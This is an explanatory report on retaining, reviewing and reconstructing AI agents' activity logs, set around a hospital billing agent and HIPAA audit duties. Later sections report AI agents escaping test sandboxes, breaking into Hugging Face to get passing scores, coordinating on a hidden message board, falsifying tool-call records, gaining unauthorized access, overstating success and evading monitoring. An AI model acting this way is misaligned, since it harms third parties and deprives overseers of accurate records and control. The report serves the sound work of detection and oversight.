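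In 2013, the Secretary of the Army acknowledged gaps in the Army's war records and ordered a search of all commands, according to ProPublica's *Army Says War Records Gap Is Real, Launches Recovery Effort*. Nearly all the records of the 82nd Airborne Division were missing. A hospital that deletes its AI agents' logs has less to fall back on than the Army did, because witnesses may remember a rocket attack for years, but nobody will remember what an agent read at a particular minute.

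### The case against keeping everything

The commanders who had drives erased had a real concern, and a hospital has a similar one. If each of its 10,000 daily runs reads one patient record, a complete six-year archive contains 21.9 million copies of patient records. A thief could steal them all by breaking into one system. Employees could look up their neighbors, and lawyers in unrelated cases could demand any records the hospital still had.

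Redaction is one option, but if software removes names before storage, the auditor can't tell whose diagnosis went to the insurer. Replacing each name with a code, such as "patient 7Q4", and keeping the list that matches codes to names elsewhere preserves the link between record and patient. This works well for database fields but less well for letters and notes. If the software missed a name in 1% of the copies, 219,000 copies would still identify someone.

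Split custody protects text that would lose its value as evidence if it were redacted. For example, a hospital can encrypt its archive and divide the key into three shares, held by the privacy office, the IT department and an outside law firm. Rebuilding the key takes any two shares. This keeps the billing team from browsing the archive, and the evidence stays readable if one share is lost. However, two of the holders must be available when an investigator requests access.

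The hospital can also restrict who reads the archive, require a case number for each search, and log the searches. These controls discourage curious staff but don't protect the archive from a court order. Only deleting the records removes that risk, but doing so also destroys the evidence.

The strongest response may be to make fewer copies. If the patient database uses the versioned tables described earlier, the archive can store queries and hashes instead of most replies. The tiered schedule above would alone reduce the number of full copies from 21.9 million to about 2 million.

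The objection is a good argument against keeping every prompt in readable form for six years, but not for deleting everything after 30 days, when many patients won't yet know they have something to complain about. A reasonable compromise is to keep a coded action log for six years and the full content, encrypted, for at least as long as complaints usually take to arrive, which the hospital can estimate from past complaints.

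### Getting records from a provider

A long retention period at the provider helps only if the hospital can get the records. Rule 17a-4 is a useful model because it regulates the outside companies that hold brokerage firms' records. Ordinarily, such a company must promise the SEC in writing that it will allow examinations and promptly supply complete copies. Many cloud companies said they couldn't promise this, since the firm controls its own records on their servers. The 2022 amendments therefore let them promise instead to help with an examination and not to impede it.

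A cloud company can give the lighter promise only if the firm can access its electronic records independently, without asking the cloud company to transfer copies or decrypt the records first. SIFMA wants the SEC to abolish these promises, saying that they discourage firms from using modern technology and that some cloud companies refuse to give them. The refusals suggest that a customer should agree on access to its records before signing, while it can still choose another supplier.

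A hospital's contract with an agent provider would need to cover at least:

- the exact records, including the text sent to the model, its output, tool calls and results, and the model version
- the retention period for each, with notice before the provider shortens it
- a deadline for suspending deletion after the hospital asks for a legal hold
- the hospital's right to export the records itself, in a format that ordinary software can read
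- access for regulators and outside auditors, including to records that the provider's subcontractors hold
- the hospital's right to test the deletion settings
- the return of all records before deletion when the contract ends or the provider goes bankrupt

The last term needs care under HIPAA. A hospital must have a contract with any company that handles patient data for it, and the contract must require the company to return or destroy the data when the contract ends, if feasible. A company that destroys the data complies, but it may also erase the only record of what the agent read.

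The hospital cannot obtain records that the provider never stored, whatever their contract says. Under a zero-retention agreement, the hospital therefore has to save the prompts and results in its own harness. If the provider runs the harness, the hospital must have copies sent to its own systems during each run.

One drawback of giving the hospital's auditors a right to obtain the provider's logs is that the patient's lawyers may then be able to obtain them too. In US lawsuits, a party usually has to hand over relevant documents under its control, including ones that another company stores for it.

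## Reviewing records when there are too many to read

From April 2011 to April 2012, someone used a former employee's login every day to open patient records at Memorial Healthcare System, which runs six hospitals in South Florida. The login, which belonged to a former employee of an affiliated doctor's practice, exposed the names, birth dates and Social Security numbers of 80,000 people. Memorial kept records of activity on its systems but did not review them regularly, according to HHS's *$5.5 million HIPAA settlement shines light on the importance of audit controls* (2017).

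Memorial reported improper access by its employees to HHS in April 2012 and supplemented the report three months later, according to Hunton Andrews Kurth's *OCR Settlement Emphasizes Importance of Audit Controls*. The improper access affected 115,143 people in total. The security failures led to identity theft and fraudulent tax returns, according to Foley Hoag's *Want to Know Why Memorial Healthcare Systems Is Paying HHS OCR*. In February 2017, Memorial paid $5.5 million and agreed to a three-year corrective plan. The payment tied for the highest HIPAA settlement at the time, according to Faegre Drinker's *Costly Failure to Safeguard Protected Health Information from Unauthorized Staff* (2017).

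HHS found that Memorial had policies on staff access but no working procedure for reviewing, changing and ending users' access rights. It also found that Memorial had failed to review activity records regularly, even though Memorial had identified this risk several times in its own risk analyses between 2007 and 2012. Memorial settled what HHS called "potential violations", so no court tested these findings.

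Simple checks would probably have caught the problem. The 80,000 people average about 220 a day, far more than one employee of a doctor's practice would normally need to look up. Memorial could also have compared its active logins with a list of current staff, without anyone reading the logs, but that check works only if affiliated practices report who has left.

### Two duties under HIPAA

HIPAA's Security Rule requires hospitals to record activity in systems that hold electronic patient data and to review those records regularly. Memorial's case shows that a hospital can keep the records and still get into trouble for not reviewing them. The rule sets no interval for the reviews. It also makes no exception for software, so the billing agent's activity needs review as much as a clerk's does.

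HHS proposed extensive changes to the Security Rule in January 2025, after a large increase in data breaches affecting 500 or more people. According to Bourque (2026), writing for the law firm Holland & Knight, the proposal contained significant changes and drew criticism from health care providers, although HHS described it as mostly adding detail to existing requirements. In mid-2026, HHS moved the projected date of the final rule from May 2026 to July 2027 and reclassified the work from "final rule stage" to "long term actions" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes*, 2026). Such dates are planning estimates (Clark Hill, *HHS Moves HIPAA Security Rule Overhaul to Long-Term Agenda*, 2026). The existing duties apply until HHS issues a final rule.

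### How hospitals screen access logs

A large hospital's access log has far too many entries for people to read, so software picks out the ones that deserve attention.

The simplest software applies fixed rules, such as flagging an employee who opens the record of someone with the same surname. More complex software looks for a link between the employee and the patient, such as an appointment, a referral or a shift on the patient's ward. If it finds none, the employee may have been snooping, or the hospital's scheduling data may be out of date.

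A third method gives each user an anomaly score, which measures how far their behavior departs from what is normal for their role. A basic version is:

z = (x − μ) / σ

Here x is the number of charts the user opened that day, μ is the average for the role and σ is the standard deviation, which measures how much the number usually varies. If billing clerks open 60 charts a day on average, with a standard deviation of 15, a clerk who opens 150 scores 6 and should get a reviewer's attention.

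Newer systems use machine learning to combine many such signals. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice*, a peer-reviewed study, tested several common classifiers on simulated hospital logs. A decision tree had the best precision (the share of flagged cases that are really abnormal) at 0.655, so about a third of its flags were false. A different classifier had the best recall (the share of abnormal cases that are flagged) at 0.977. A third classifier had the best balance of the two, with a combined score (F1) of 0.775.

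These figures are hard to apply to a working hospital. In a related test on detecting malicious access, some classifiers achieved perfect precision, which suggests that the simulated culprits were easier to spot than real ones would be. *Enhancing healthcare information security through VAE-driven anomaly detection in EHR access patterns* reports that tests on real audit logs are rare, and that researchers have not thoroughly examined practical matters such as setting a baseline for each role and adjusting thresholds to reduce false alarms.

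### Why an agent confuses the screening

Hospitals designed these signals for people. Suppose the billing agent now handles 5,000 charts a night:

| Signal | Use with staff | Result with the billing agent |
|---|---|---|
| The login belongs to someone who has left | finds cases like Memorial's | still works if the inventory shows when each agent retired |
| The user and patient share a surname | finds snooping on relatives | never triggers |
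| No appointment or referral links the user to the patient | finds snooping on strangers | triggers for every chart |
| The user is active at odd hours | may find a stolen login | triggers every night |
| The user opens far more charts than colleagues do | finds bulk copying | triggers every night |

Measured against the billing clerks, the agent's anomaly score is (5,000 − 60) / 15, or about 329. The hospital would soon exempt the agent from the check or give it its own baseline. Suppose that baseline has an average of 5,000 charts a night and a standard deviation of 200. If the agent opens 5,000 charts for its work and another 100 it had no reason to open, its score is only 0.5, which is within its normal nightly variation.

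A better check for an agent compares the charts it opened with the charts it needed for the claims on its work list. Any chart it opened but didn't need requires an explanation. This check can find one unnecessary chart among 5,001, however busy the night was. It is easier to do for an agent than for a nurse, who may help a colleague's patient without anyone updating a list. But it can't reveal misuse of a chart the agent needed, and a disclosure to the wrong insurer could easily involve such a chart.

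### What a random sample can find

To find problems of that kind, someone has to look at what the agent did during a run. As in the earlier storage estimate, suppose the hospital's agents complete 10,000 runs a day. A random 2% sample would be 200 runs. At 15 minutes each, reviewing them would take 50 hours a day, or more than six full-time jobs.

If one run that day was bad, the reviewers have a 2% chance of picking it. With k bad runs, and a fraction p of all runs reviewed, the chance of picking at least one is:

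1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With ten bad runs, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. To raise that chance to 95%, the hospital would have to read about 26% of its runs. All these figures assume that reviewers recognize every bad run they read.

Random samples are much better at finding common faults. If a faulty prompt spoils 150 of the 10,000 runs, a 2% sample of 200 runs has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If reviewers find nothing wrong in the sample, the hospital can be fairly confident that fewer than 1.5% of all its runs were bad, although that could still mean almost 150 bad runs a day.

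The hospital can do better by concentrating on the runs that could do the most harm. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 runs sent an email outside the hospital. If the reviewers use all 200 readings on those, they have a 20% chance of catching an improper email if there is only one, and about an 89% chance of catching at least one if there are ten. They still need to read some of the other 9,000 runs, or they will never find a fault there.

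### Automated reviewers and false alarms

A program can read the records of every run. It is now typical to have one advanced AI agent monitor another by reviewing its actions and written reasoning, according to the UK government's AI Security Institute in its post *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

Suppose that the hospital's automated reviewer catches 95% of bad runs and wrongly flags 1% of good ones. This sounds accurate, but bad runs may be very rare. If only one of the 10,000 runs is bad, the reviewer has a 95% chance of flagging it and will also flag about 100 good ones:

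9,999 × 0.01 ≈ 100 false alarms
1 × 0.95 = 0.95 real cases

Fewer than 1 in 100 flags would then be correct. The proportion depends heavily on how common bad runs are:

| Bad runs in 10,000 | Expected real cases flagged | Expected false alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 100 | 0.9% |
| 10 | 9.5 | 100 | 9% |
| 200 | 190 | 98 | 66% |

The last row is realistic for some kinds of misbehavior. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe overstatement of success in around 2% of them, and severe evasion of monitoring about as often. A billing agent does different work, so the hospital would need to measure its own rate.

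The same effect makes published precision figures misleading. Suppose a classifier is tested on 10,000 accesses, of which 1,000 are abnormal, and it catches 950 of the abnormal ones with a precision of 65.5%. It must also have flagged about 500 of the 9,000 normal ones, or 5.6%. In a hospital where only 10 of 10,000 accesses are abnormal, the same classifier would raise about 555 false alarms and catch 9 or 10 real cases, so its precision would fall to under 2%.

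Even with 100 false alarms for each real case, the automated reviewer is far more useful than the random sample. Staff would read about 101 runs in 25 hours instead of 200 runs in 50 hours, and the chance that those runs include the bad one would rise from 2% to 95%.

Staff who see 100 false alarms in a row may stop reading carefully. If a tired reviewer recognizes a real case only 60% of the time, the chance of catching the bad run falls to 57%. Someone also has to act on an alert quickly, and OpenAI missed early alerts in the Hugging Face incident.

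### What better records change

Many false alarms come from gaps in the log. Suppose 80 of the day's 100 false alarms occur because the log records that the agent opened a chart but not which claim it was working on. If the harness adds the claim number to each entry, a program can match the chart to the claim and clear those 80 without human help. Staff then have about 21 runs to read, which takes a little over five hours. The share of flags that are correct rises from about 1 in 106 to about 1 in 22 without any improvement to the automated reviewer.

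If the records contain the right fields, the hospital can sometimes avoid sampling and scoring. For example, a program could check all 10,000 runs against the earlier rule about emailing insurers after reading restricted information.

Better records won't settle questions of judgment, such as whether the agent needed to read a whole psychiatric history to correct one code. But reviewers would have more time for these questions if programs handled the rest.

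### Reading in two stages

Having a model read records costs far more than storing them. The hospital produces 20 gigabytes of records a day, or about 5 billion tokens (the short pieces of text that models process). At an assumed price of $0.50 per million tokens, reading everything once would cost $2,500 a day, or about $75,000 a month. Storing six years of these records would cost about $880 a month, according to the earlier estimate.

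One remedy is to run a cheap filter first, such as a search for outside email addresses, and give the model only what the filter picks out. If that is 2% of the text, the monthly bill falls to about $1,500. But the model can't catch anything the filter misses. If the filter picks out 90% of bad runs and the model catches 95% of those, the hospital catches 85.5% of all bad runs.

Anthropic had this problem on a much larger scale. In July 2026, it disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests that were supposed to be offline. It found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. Because there were so many, Anthropic relied on an AI agent's search, which missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. Staff found that set in August while assembling transcripts to share with METR, a nonprofit that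 evaluates advanced AI models. The set contained a fourth incident, from January, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages. In the first, it looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%. In the second, Claude reviewed the flagged transcripts. The search found all four known incidents again and no others as severe.

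Finding the known cases again is a sensible test, but four cases are too few to show how reliable the search was. A method that catches half of incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. All four also came from tests built by the same outside partner, so a different kind of incident might be harder to find.

A hospital can test its reviewer by planting artificial bad runs among the real ones. If the reviewer catches 60 out of 60, the hospital can be fairly confident that the reviewer catches at least 95% of similar runs. The planted runs should cover different kinds of violation, and the hospital should repeat the test when it changes the reviewer, the agent or the log format. AISI reports from its own testing that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, so a catch rate measured last year may no longer apply.

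### What outsiders can check

A customer can run such tests on its own reviewer, but usually has to trust a provider's description of its monitoring. METR's work with Anthropic gives some idea of how much even a specialist can verify.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses the danger from misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers did not intend. An appendix covers how Anthropic monitors the use of its models inside the company, tests of that monitoring, and its limitations. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the report's argument on behalf of METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They had the internal version of the report, and examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

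Someone with only the public report would therefore have overrated the monitoring and had no way to discover the mistake. The reviewers still thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

METR's reviewers worked only from the internal report and described their review as relatively lightweight. They could assess Anthropic's account of its monitoring but could not read the transcripts to see what the monitoring had missed. For an earlier report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic had given METR other materials as well as the unredacted text, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026).

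Anthropic had the right to veto the October review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed no conclusions during Anthropic's pre-publication check. Anthropic does not seem to have replied publicly to their criticism of its monitoring.

Five days before the review came out, Anthropic announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish all its safety evidence because some would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, so it is letting outside evaluators see the evidence and publish their conclusions. Boero reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto what they publish.

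Anthropic can still redact the evidence behind those conclusions. In November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, not of monitoring. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the aim was to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and say whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence. Readers could therefore see where they had to rely on METR's judgment, which the public version of a company's own report usually doesn't show.

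A hospital has much less bargaining power than METR, but it can ask its provider for figures that reveal no trade secrets or patient data. These include how many planted violations the provider's monitoring caught, how many good runs it wrongly flagged, what share of alerts a person read, and how long that took.

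## Reconstructing an incident from several organizations' records

Once a reviewer or a complaint points to a particular night, someone has to work out what happened from records that the hospital, its provider and the insurers hold separately.

### The procedure

1. **Preserve the evidence.** Suspend deletion everywhere, including at outside companies, and copy logs before anyone repairs a system. Wiping a compromised machine stops an intruder, but it also erases whatever evidence was only on that machine.
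2. **List the sources.** For each one, note who holds it, what period it covers, what it leaves out and who could have edited it.
3. **Align the clocks.** Work out how far each system's clock was from the others, and convert every time to one standard, usually UTC. If one log uses New York time in December and another uses UTC, their entries are five hours apart.
4. **Link events by shared identifiers.** A message number in both the hospital's and the insurer's mail logs is a strong link, while a shared account name or a similar time is a weak one.
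5. **Mark the gaps.** Write down every period and every system for which records are missing, so that nobody later reads silence as inactivity.
6. **State each finding with its limits.** Name the records it rests on and what they can't show.

A finding might look like this:

```
finding      message 88c1 reached the former insurer at 02:16:22
rests on     harness log and mail log (hospital), received copy (insurer)
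time error   up to 0.2 seconds either way
not shown    who at the insurer opened it
```

Gaps can be hard to spot because a log that has lost entries looks the same as a log from a quiet week. In November 2025, OpenAI split one of its services into several smaller ones. Because one of the new services was missing a setting, it dropped audit log events for part of OpenAI's developer platform. OpenAI had no alert for a fall in the number of events, and it opened an incident only on February 19, 2026, after customers reported the problem. A customer investigating an incident from that December could have searched the log, found nothing and wrongly concluded that nothing had happened. Comparing the number of entries with earlier weeks is an easy way to check for such gaps.

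### Two clocks and ten actions

Suppose the mail server's clock runs ahead of the harness's clock by some unknown amount, up to two seconds. The mail server logs an email at 02:16:22.0, so by the harness's clock the email left at some moment between 02:16:20.0 and 02:16:22.0. If the agent takes five actions a second, then the number of actions whose order is uncertain is about:

5 actions per second × 2 seconds = 10 actions

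Any of those ten actions could have come before or after the email. If one of them was the lookup that returned a restriction on the patient's file, the auditor can't tell whether the model had that information when it wrote the email. If the mail server's clock could also be two seconds behind, the window doubles to four seconds, which covers about 20 actions.

An exchange that both systems recorded can narrow down the difference between their clocks. Suppose the harness sent a request to the mail server at 20.0 seconds past the minute and got the reply at 20.4, and the mail server logged the request at 22.3. The server must have logged the request between 20.0 and 20.4 on the harness's clock, so its own clock was between 1.9 and 2.3 seconds ahead. That leaves an uncertainty of 0.4 seconds, enough time for about two actions. Clocks drift, so the auditor should repeat this with exchanges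 from different parts of the night.

The content of the records can also establish the order of events. If the email quotes a reference number that the agent could have got only from a certain lookup, the lookup came first, even if its timestamp is later. Many questions don't need such precise timing. The billing agent opened the patient's record at 02:14 and sent the email at 02:16, so a two-second clock error doesn't change the order.

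### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks escaped a closed research environment and broke into parts of the AI hosting company Hugging Face's production systems. They were looking for ways to get a passing score on their tasks, and they took credentials, source code and some private data.

This happened in research evaluations, not in a customer's deployment, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do. It is still the best-documented case of investigators reconstructing the work of many agents from two companies' records. OpenAI published a technical report on it in August.

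OpenAI's staff noticed signs of trouble several times before they understood what was going on:

| Date | What staff noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and cases of forbidden internet access. | Agents went on using the message board in June. |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool flagged network scanning. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity test and found that agents were using an internal software store as a message board. | On-call staff advised that the test didn't have to stop. |
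| July 5 | After the store crashed, responders found an administrator-level compromise. | They took the store offline, kept its data and set up a new one. Tests resumed on July 7. |
| July 19 | A monitoring tool flagged unusual activity by accounts belonging to the store. | Responders began stopping the tests that day. |

All of these signals concerned the same software store, or the message board that agents had built in it. The June 27 responders had already found the message board, but during the crash response on July 5 and 6, the incident response leaders did not know about it or see why it mattered. OpenAI had the evidence, but nobody had put it together. If each team had filed its observations under the name of the affected system, a search for that name might have been enough to connect them. This is easier to see in hindsight, though OpenAI acknowledges that some of the early signals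 could have triggered an earlier response.

By design, many research workloads logged in to the store with one shared credential, much like the hospital's svc-billing account, so an investigator needed the agents' own transcripts to find out which agent had written a file. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads after the July 5 discovery.

### How the two investigations met

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the intrusion to an autonomous system of AI agents. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17 as an ordinary customer to ask whether its data was affected, neither company knew that OpenAI's agents were responsible.

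The July 19 alert didn't mention Hugging Face either. On July 20, OpenAI's responders examined files that the agents had left in an account at an outside storage service, and found Hugging Face credentials among them. When the two companies compared notes, three things matched:

- Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials in response to its own intrusion.
- The hostname (network name) of OpenAI's software store appeared in Hugging Face's investigation.
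- The same outside storage account appeared in both investigations.

OpenAI says the credentials raised the possibility that the two companies were investigating the same incident, but two unrelated intruders can end up with the same stolen credential. The hostname is much harder to explain by coincidence, because it belonged to a system that OpenAI ran. If the two companies had compared hostnames on July 17, they might have found the link three days earlier.

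Each company's records also lacked something that the other's had. Hugging Face could see what happened on its own servers, but had no access to the agents' instructions or written reasoning. OpenAI had those, but learned from Hugging Face which credentials an intruder had taken.

Some details in OpenAI's description of the incident are still inconsistent. The narrative mentions one persistent account that an agent created on the software store after gaining administrator access on June 26, but the timeline lists two, created nine minutes apart. Although this makes little difference to the overall story, a responder who relied on the narrative and later found the second account could mistake it for a new intrusion.

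### What METR and Redwood could examine

OpenAI also let in three outside investigators, two from METR and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports what they found in six days at OpenAI's offices. They had about 1,300 transcripts, with the models' written reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from the main message board.

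The investigators counted roughly 1,200 agents that used the board between July 8 and July 13 and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. To check whether they had the right transcripts, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that wrote each one. They estimated that the agents whose transcripts they had collected were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Because many transcripts had pieces missing, they estimated that they could see a bit over 90% of the activity.

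For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts that it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. These were useful for studying the attack but poor for estimating how many agents used the board without attacking anyone. For the third visit, OpenAI searched for use of the board itself and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which were already in the first set. Wijk and colleagues substantially revised their report after each of the later visits.

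The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, and OpenAI told the investigators that it couldn't reconstruct those within the time and computing power available. The investigators estimated them instead, so their hour-by-hour account of the attack may contain small errors.

There was too much text for anyone to read in six days, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to search and summarize it, using about $400,000 in computing credits from OpenAI. The model was also one of the two behind the attack, though only about 5% of the agents involved ran on it. The investigators found errors in its analysis that they had missed for some time, and they can't rule out that it misled them. The counts are probably more reliable than the anecdotes, because the investigators could check samples of messages but often couldn't read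 enough of a transcript to confirm a summary.

The limits of their assignment were at least as important:

- The assignment covered June 26 to July 13, and almost all of the data came from July 7 or later. The May activity and the events of July 19 were out of scope.
- So were OpenAI's safeguards, its response and the accuracy of its own report, which the investigators did not see before publication.
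- They could request data but couldn't retrieve it from OpenAI's systems themselves.
- They couldn't run the internal model that accounted for about 95% of the agents.

The investigators therefore interpreted the evidence independently but did not collect it independently. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, although the investigators state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from the redactions they noted.

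The two reports are hard to reconcile on whether agents falsified records of their tool calls. OpenAI found no case in which an agent's attempt to falsify its tool calls affected the logs that OpenAI's graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence of falsified tool calls in at least 96 of the transcripts OpenAI gave them. Both findings could be true if the monitors read a different copy of the log, but neither report settles this. The falsified entries the investigators found were all small, obvious tests, and more careful ones would have been harder to find.

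### The wider review of OpenAI's logs

After the incident, OpenAI began searching its older training and evaluation records for similar behavior. By September it had notified dozens of outside organizations, as reported in *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026). It started with cases where its models may have bypassed someone's security or disrupted a service. On September 25, it added that some agents had sent training and evaluation data out through other companies' services. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, the July intrusion remains the most severe case of its kind the company has identified.

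Outsiders found some of the other cases first. Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher, discovered that the agents had used two Hugging Face accounts to probe the company's servers as early as May 13, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI’s Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026), a Reuters report. OpenAI replied that its technical report had disclosed the May 13 event, but the technical report mentions only one exposed credential, which an agent used to look for a file. Researchers who reviewed the new evidence said the activity appeared to go further, though they found no sign that the probing succeeded or was part of the July attack.

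In another case, which affected the software repository RubyGems, OpenAI's staff did not realize that the company's AI was responsible until an outside safety group found the activity, according to two people familiar with the matter.

OpenAI holds the most complete records of what its agents did, but the affected organizations may be the first to recognize that something was wrong. The number of organizations notified so far is therefore best treated as a minimum. The review was still under way in late September, and OpenAI expected it to take significant time and resources.

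### The flash crash and the Consolidated Audit Trail

US financial regulators faced a similar task in 2010. On the afternoon of May 6, the Dow Jones index fell by almost 1,000 points and recovered most of the loss within minutes, an event now known as the flash crash. The SEC and the CFTC published their joint report on September 30, nearly five months later. The same shares traded on many exchanges and private venues, and no single set of records covered an order from the customer through the broker to the trade.

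In 2012, the SEC ordered the exchanges to build the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), which collects a report on every step in the life of an order for US shares and options and links the steps by shared identifiers. Brokerage firms must generally keep their clocks within 50 milliseconds of NIST's official time, and exchanges within 100 microseconds. An error of 50 milliseconds would hardly ever leave the order of two actions in doubt for an agent that takes five actions a second, but a trading firm that sends 10,000 messages a second would send 500 in that time.

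Brokerage firms began reporting to the system in June 2020, ten years after the crash. By 2025, the annual budget for the central system was about $250 million, several times what its planners had forecast.

Critics also objected that a government-mandated database of every investor's trades would be a valuable target for hackers. Plaintiffs in a 2024 lawsuit argued that it amounted to an unconstitutional search. In February 2025, the SEC dropped the requirement to report customers' names, addresses and birth years. That July, a federal appeals court struck down the SEC's order on how to pay for the system. The SEC has since been reviewing the CAT's scope and cost.

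A central database of everything AI agents do would face stronger objections of the same kind, because an agent's records can contain diagnoses and private letters as well as trades. But much of the CAT's value for reconstruction comes from its shared identifiers and its clock rule, and neither requires a central database. A hospital and an insurer could agree to log the same number for each message and keep their clocks accurate, while each kept its own records until an investigator needed them.

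### What developers and deployers should keep

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, try to work out which records an investigator will need. They start by dividing the possible causes of an incident into three groups. System factors, such as training data or standing instructions, come from how developers built the agent. Contextual factors, such as a misleading document, come from the particular task. "Cognitive errors" are visible failures in the agent's work, such as overlooking a line in a file, and the term doesn't imply that the agent has a mind.

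They then list the information that would help to distinguish these causes:

| Category | What to keep | In the billing example |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | inputs and outputs of the model and of the software around it, written reasoning, times, and session and component identifiers | the text the model read before it wrote the email |
| System documentation and access | exact versions and settings, change logs, and a way for investigators to use the same model version | whether someone edited the prompt the day before |
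| Tool information | calls the agent made or attempted, what came back, errors, how it got access, and the tool's state before, during and after | the insurance code in the database at 02:10 |

Ezell and colleagues distinguish what belongs in an incident report from what a company should keep in case investigators ask for it. A report might include the model version, the tools and a redacted log, while the full prompts stay with the company. They recommend keeping complete logs for a default period, and for longer if an investigation begins or where an incident is more likely or could do more harm. A hospital's billing agent would be a good candidate for longer retention.

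They apply the framework to EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. Public information shows that the software failed to filter the email. It doesn't show whether Copilot failed to tell the hidden instructions from the user's request, or recognized the difference and followed the hidden instructions anyway. The two failures call for different repairs, and investigators would need the logs and Copilot's written reasoning to choose between them.

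The proposed framework specifies what each company should keep, but in cases like OpenAI's it gives little help with merging several companies' records. Two companies could follow it fully and still have no common identifier in their records. A deployer that adopts the framework should add a shared trace number and a record of clock accuracy.

### Recovering authorship when the logs are missing

If nobody kept the logs, a document that several agents wrote together may still contain clues about who wrote which part. Nian and colleagues report tests of a method called implicit execution tracing. As each agent writes, the software slightly shifts the choice of next token according to that agent's secret key. Readers don't notice the pattern, but an auditor who has the keys can slide a window along the text, score each stretch against every key, and find where one agent's writing stops and another's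 begins.

In groups of four to six agents, the method attributed 81.8% to 86.7% of tokens to the right agent. In a harder test, with all information that identified the agents removed, the rate fell to between 21.5% and 24.5%. Other methods attributed between 0% and 4.2% correctly.

The lower figures are hard to interpret. With four to six agents, random guessing would be right about 17% to 25% of the time, so if the method's score is simply the share of correct attributions, it did no better than chance. The other methods scored well below chance, which suggests that the test used a stricter measure. Either way, attributions that are wrong three times out of four are too unreliable to justify blaming anyone.

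Even the better result wouldn't resolve the patient's complaint. Suppose the email to the insurer has 200 tokens and the method attributes 85% of them correctly. The diagnosis may take up three tokens, which could easily be among the 30 misattributed ones. The method also works only on text that agents wrote, so it can't show that an agent opened a patient's record, changed a claim or skipped an approval. It recovers the order of passages in the final document, which can differ from the order in which agents passed work to each other.

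The hospital would also have to set up the method in advance and control how the model picks its tokens, which many providers don't let customers do. A hospital that can plan that far ahead can switch on logging instead. Nian and colleagues likewise present the method as a supplement to logs, because it can't check whether an agent followed a rule or repair a record that someone has altered.

### The billing complaint, solved with good records

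On December 8, 2026, a patient tells the hospital that a former insurer has sent a letter mentioning a recent diagnosis. The letter quotes claim 88213.

The hospital suspends deletion the same day and asks its provider and the insurer to do the same. Its security team recalculates the final hash of the log for the night of December 1 and compares it with the hash that an outside accountant received at 06:00 that morning. The two match, so nobody has changed the log since then.

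The claim number leads to run 7f3a, and the run number links the harness log to the hospital's other logs:

```
02:10  email-agent   reads insurance record, code 4417
02:14  coding-agent  opens the patient's record
02:15  claims-agent  adds the missing diagnosis code to claim 88213
02:16  email-agent   tries to email the insurer with the visit note attached
                     rule 9 blocks the email
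02:16  email-agent   sends message 88c1 with the diagnosis code only
09:00  clerk         corrects the insurance code to 4471
```

The insurer confirms that it received message 88c1, and its copy has the same text as the hospital's. So the diagnosis did go to a company that no longer covered the patient.

To find out why the email went to the wrong company, the auditor checks the versioned insurance table, which shows that code 4417 had been in the file since a clerk registered the patient on November 3. The model's saved input for the email contains nothing about a new insurer. When the auditor reruns the same model on that input with the code changed to 4471, it nearly always writes to the new insurer. The wrong code is therefore very likely the cause.

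The two stored drafts show that the agent removed the attachment that rule 9 prohibits rather than disguising it, so the blocked attempt is less suspicious than it first looks. No restriction on disclosure was in force for this patient that night, so the rule about care that a patient has paid for in full doesn't apply. A privacy officer still has to decide how serious the mistaken disclosure was and whom the hospital must notify.

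The auditor also searches for everything else that used the wrong code. The original claim had gone to the same insurer in November, but the insurer rejected it because it lacked the diagnosis. The search finds no other message that sent the diagnosis to the insurer, though it can't rule out a phone call. The hospital's records also can't show who at the insurer read the email.

The hospital corrects its registration procedure but doesn't change the agent's instructions, except perhaps to add a check that a patient's coverage is current before any email goes out.

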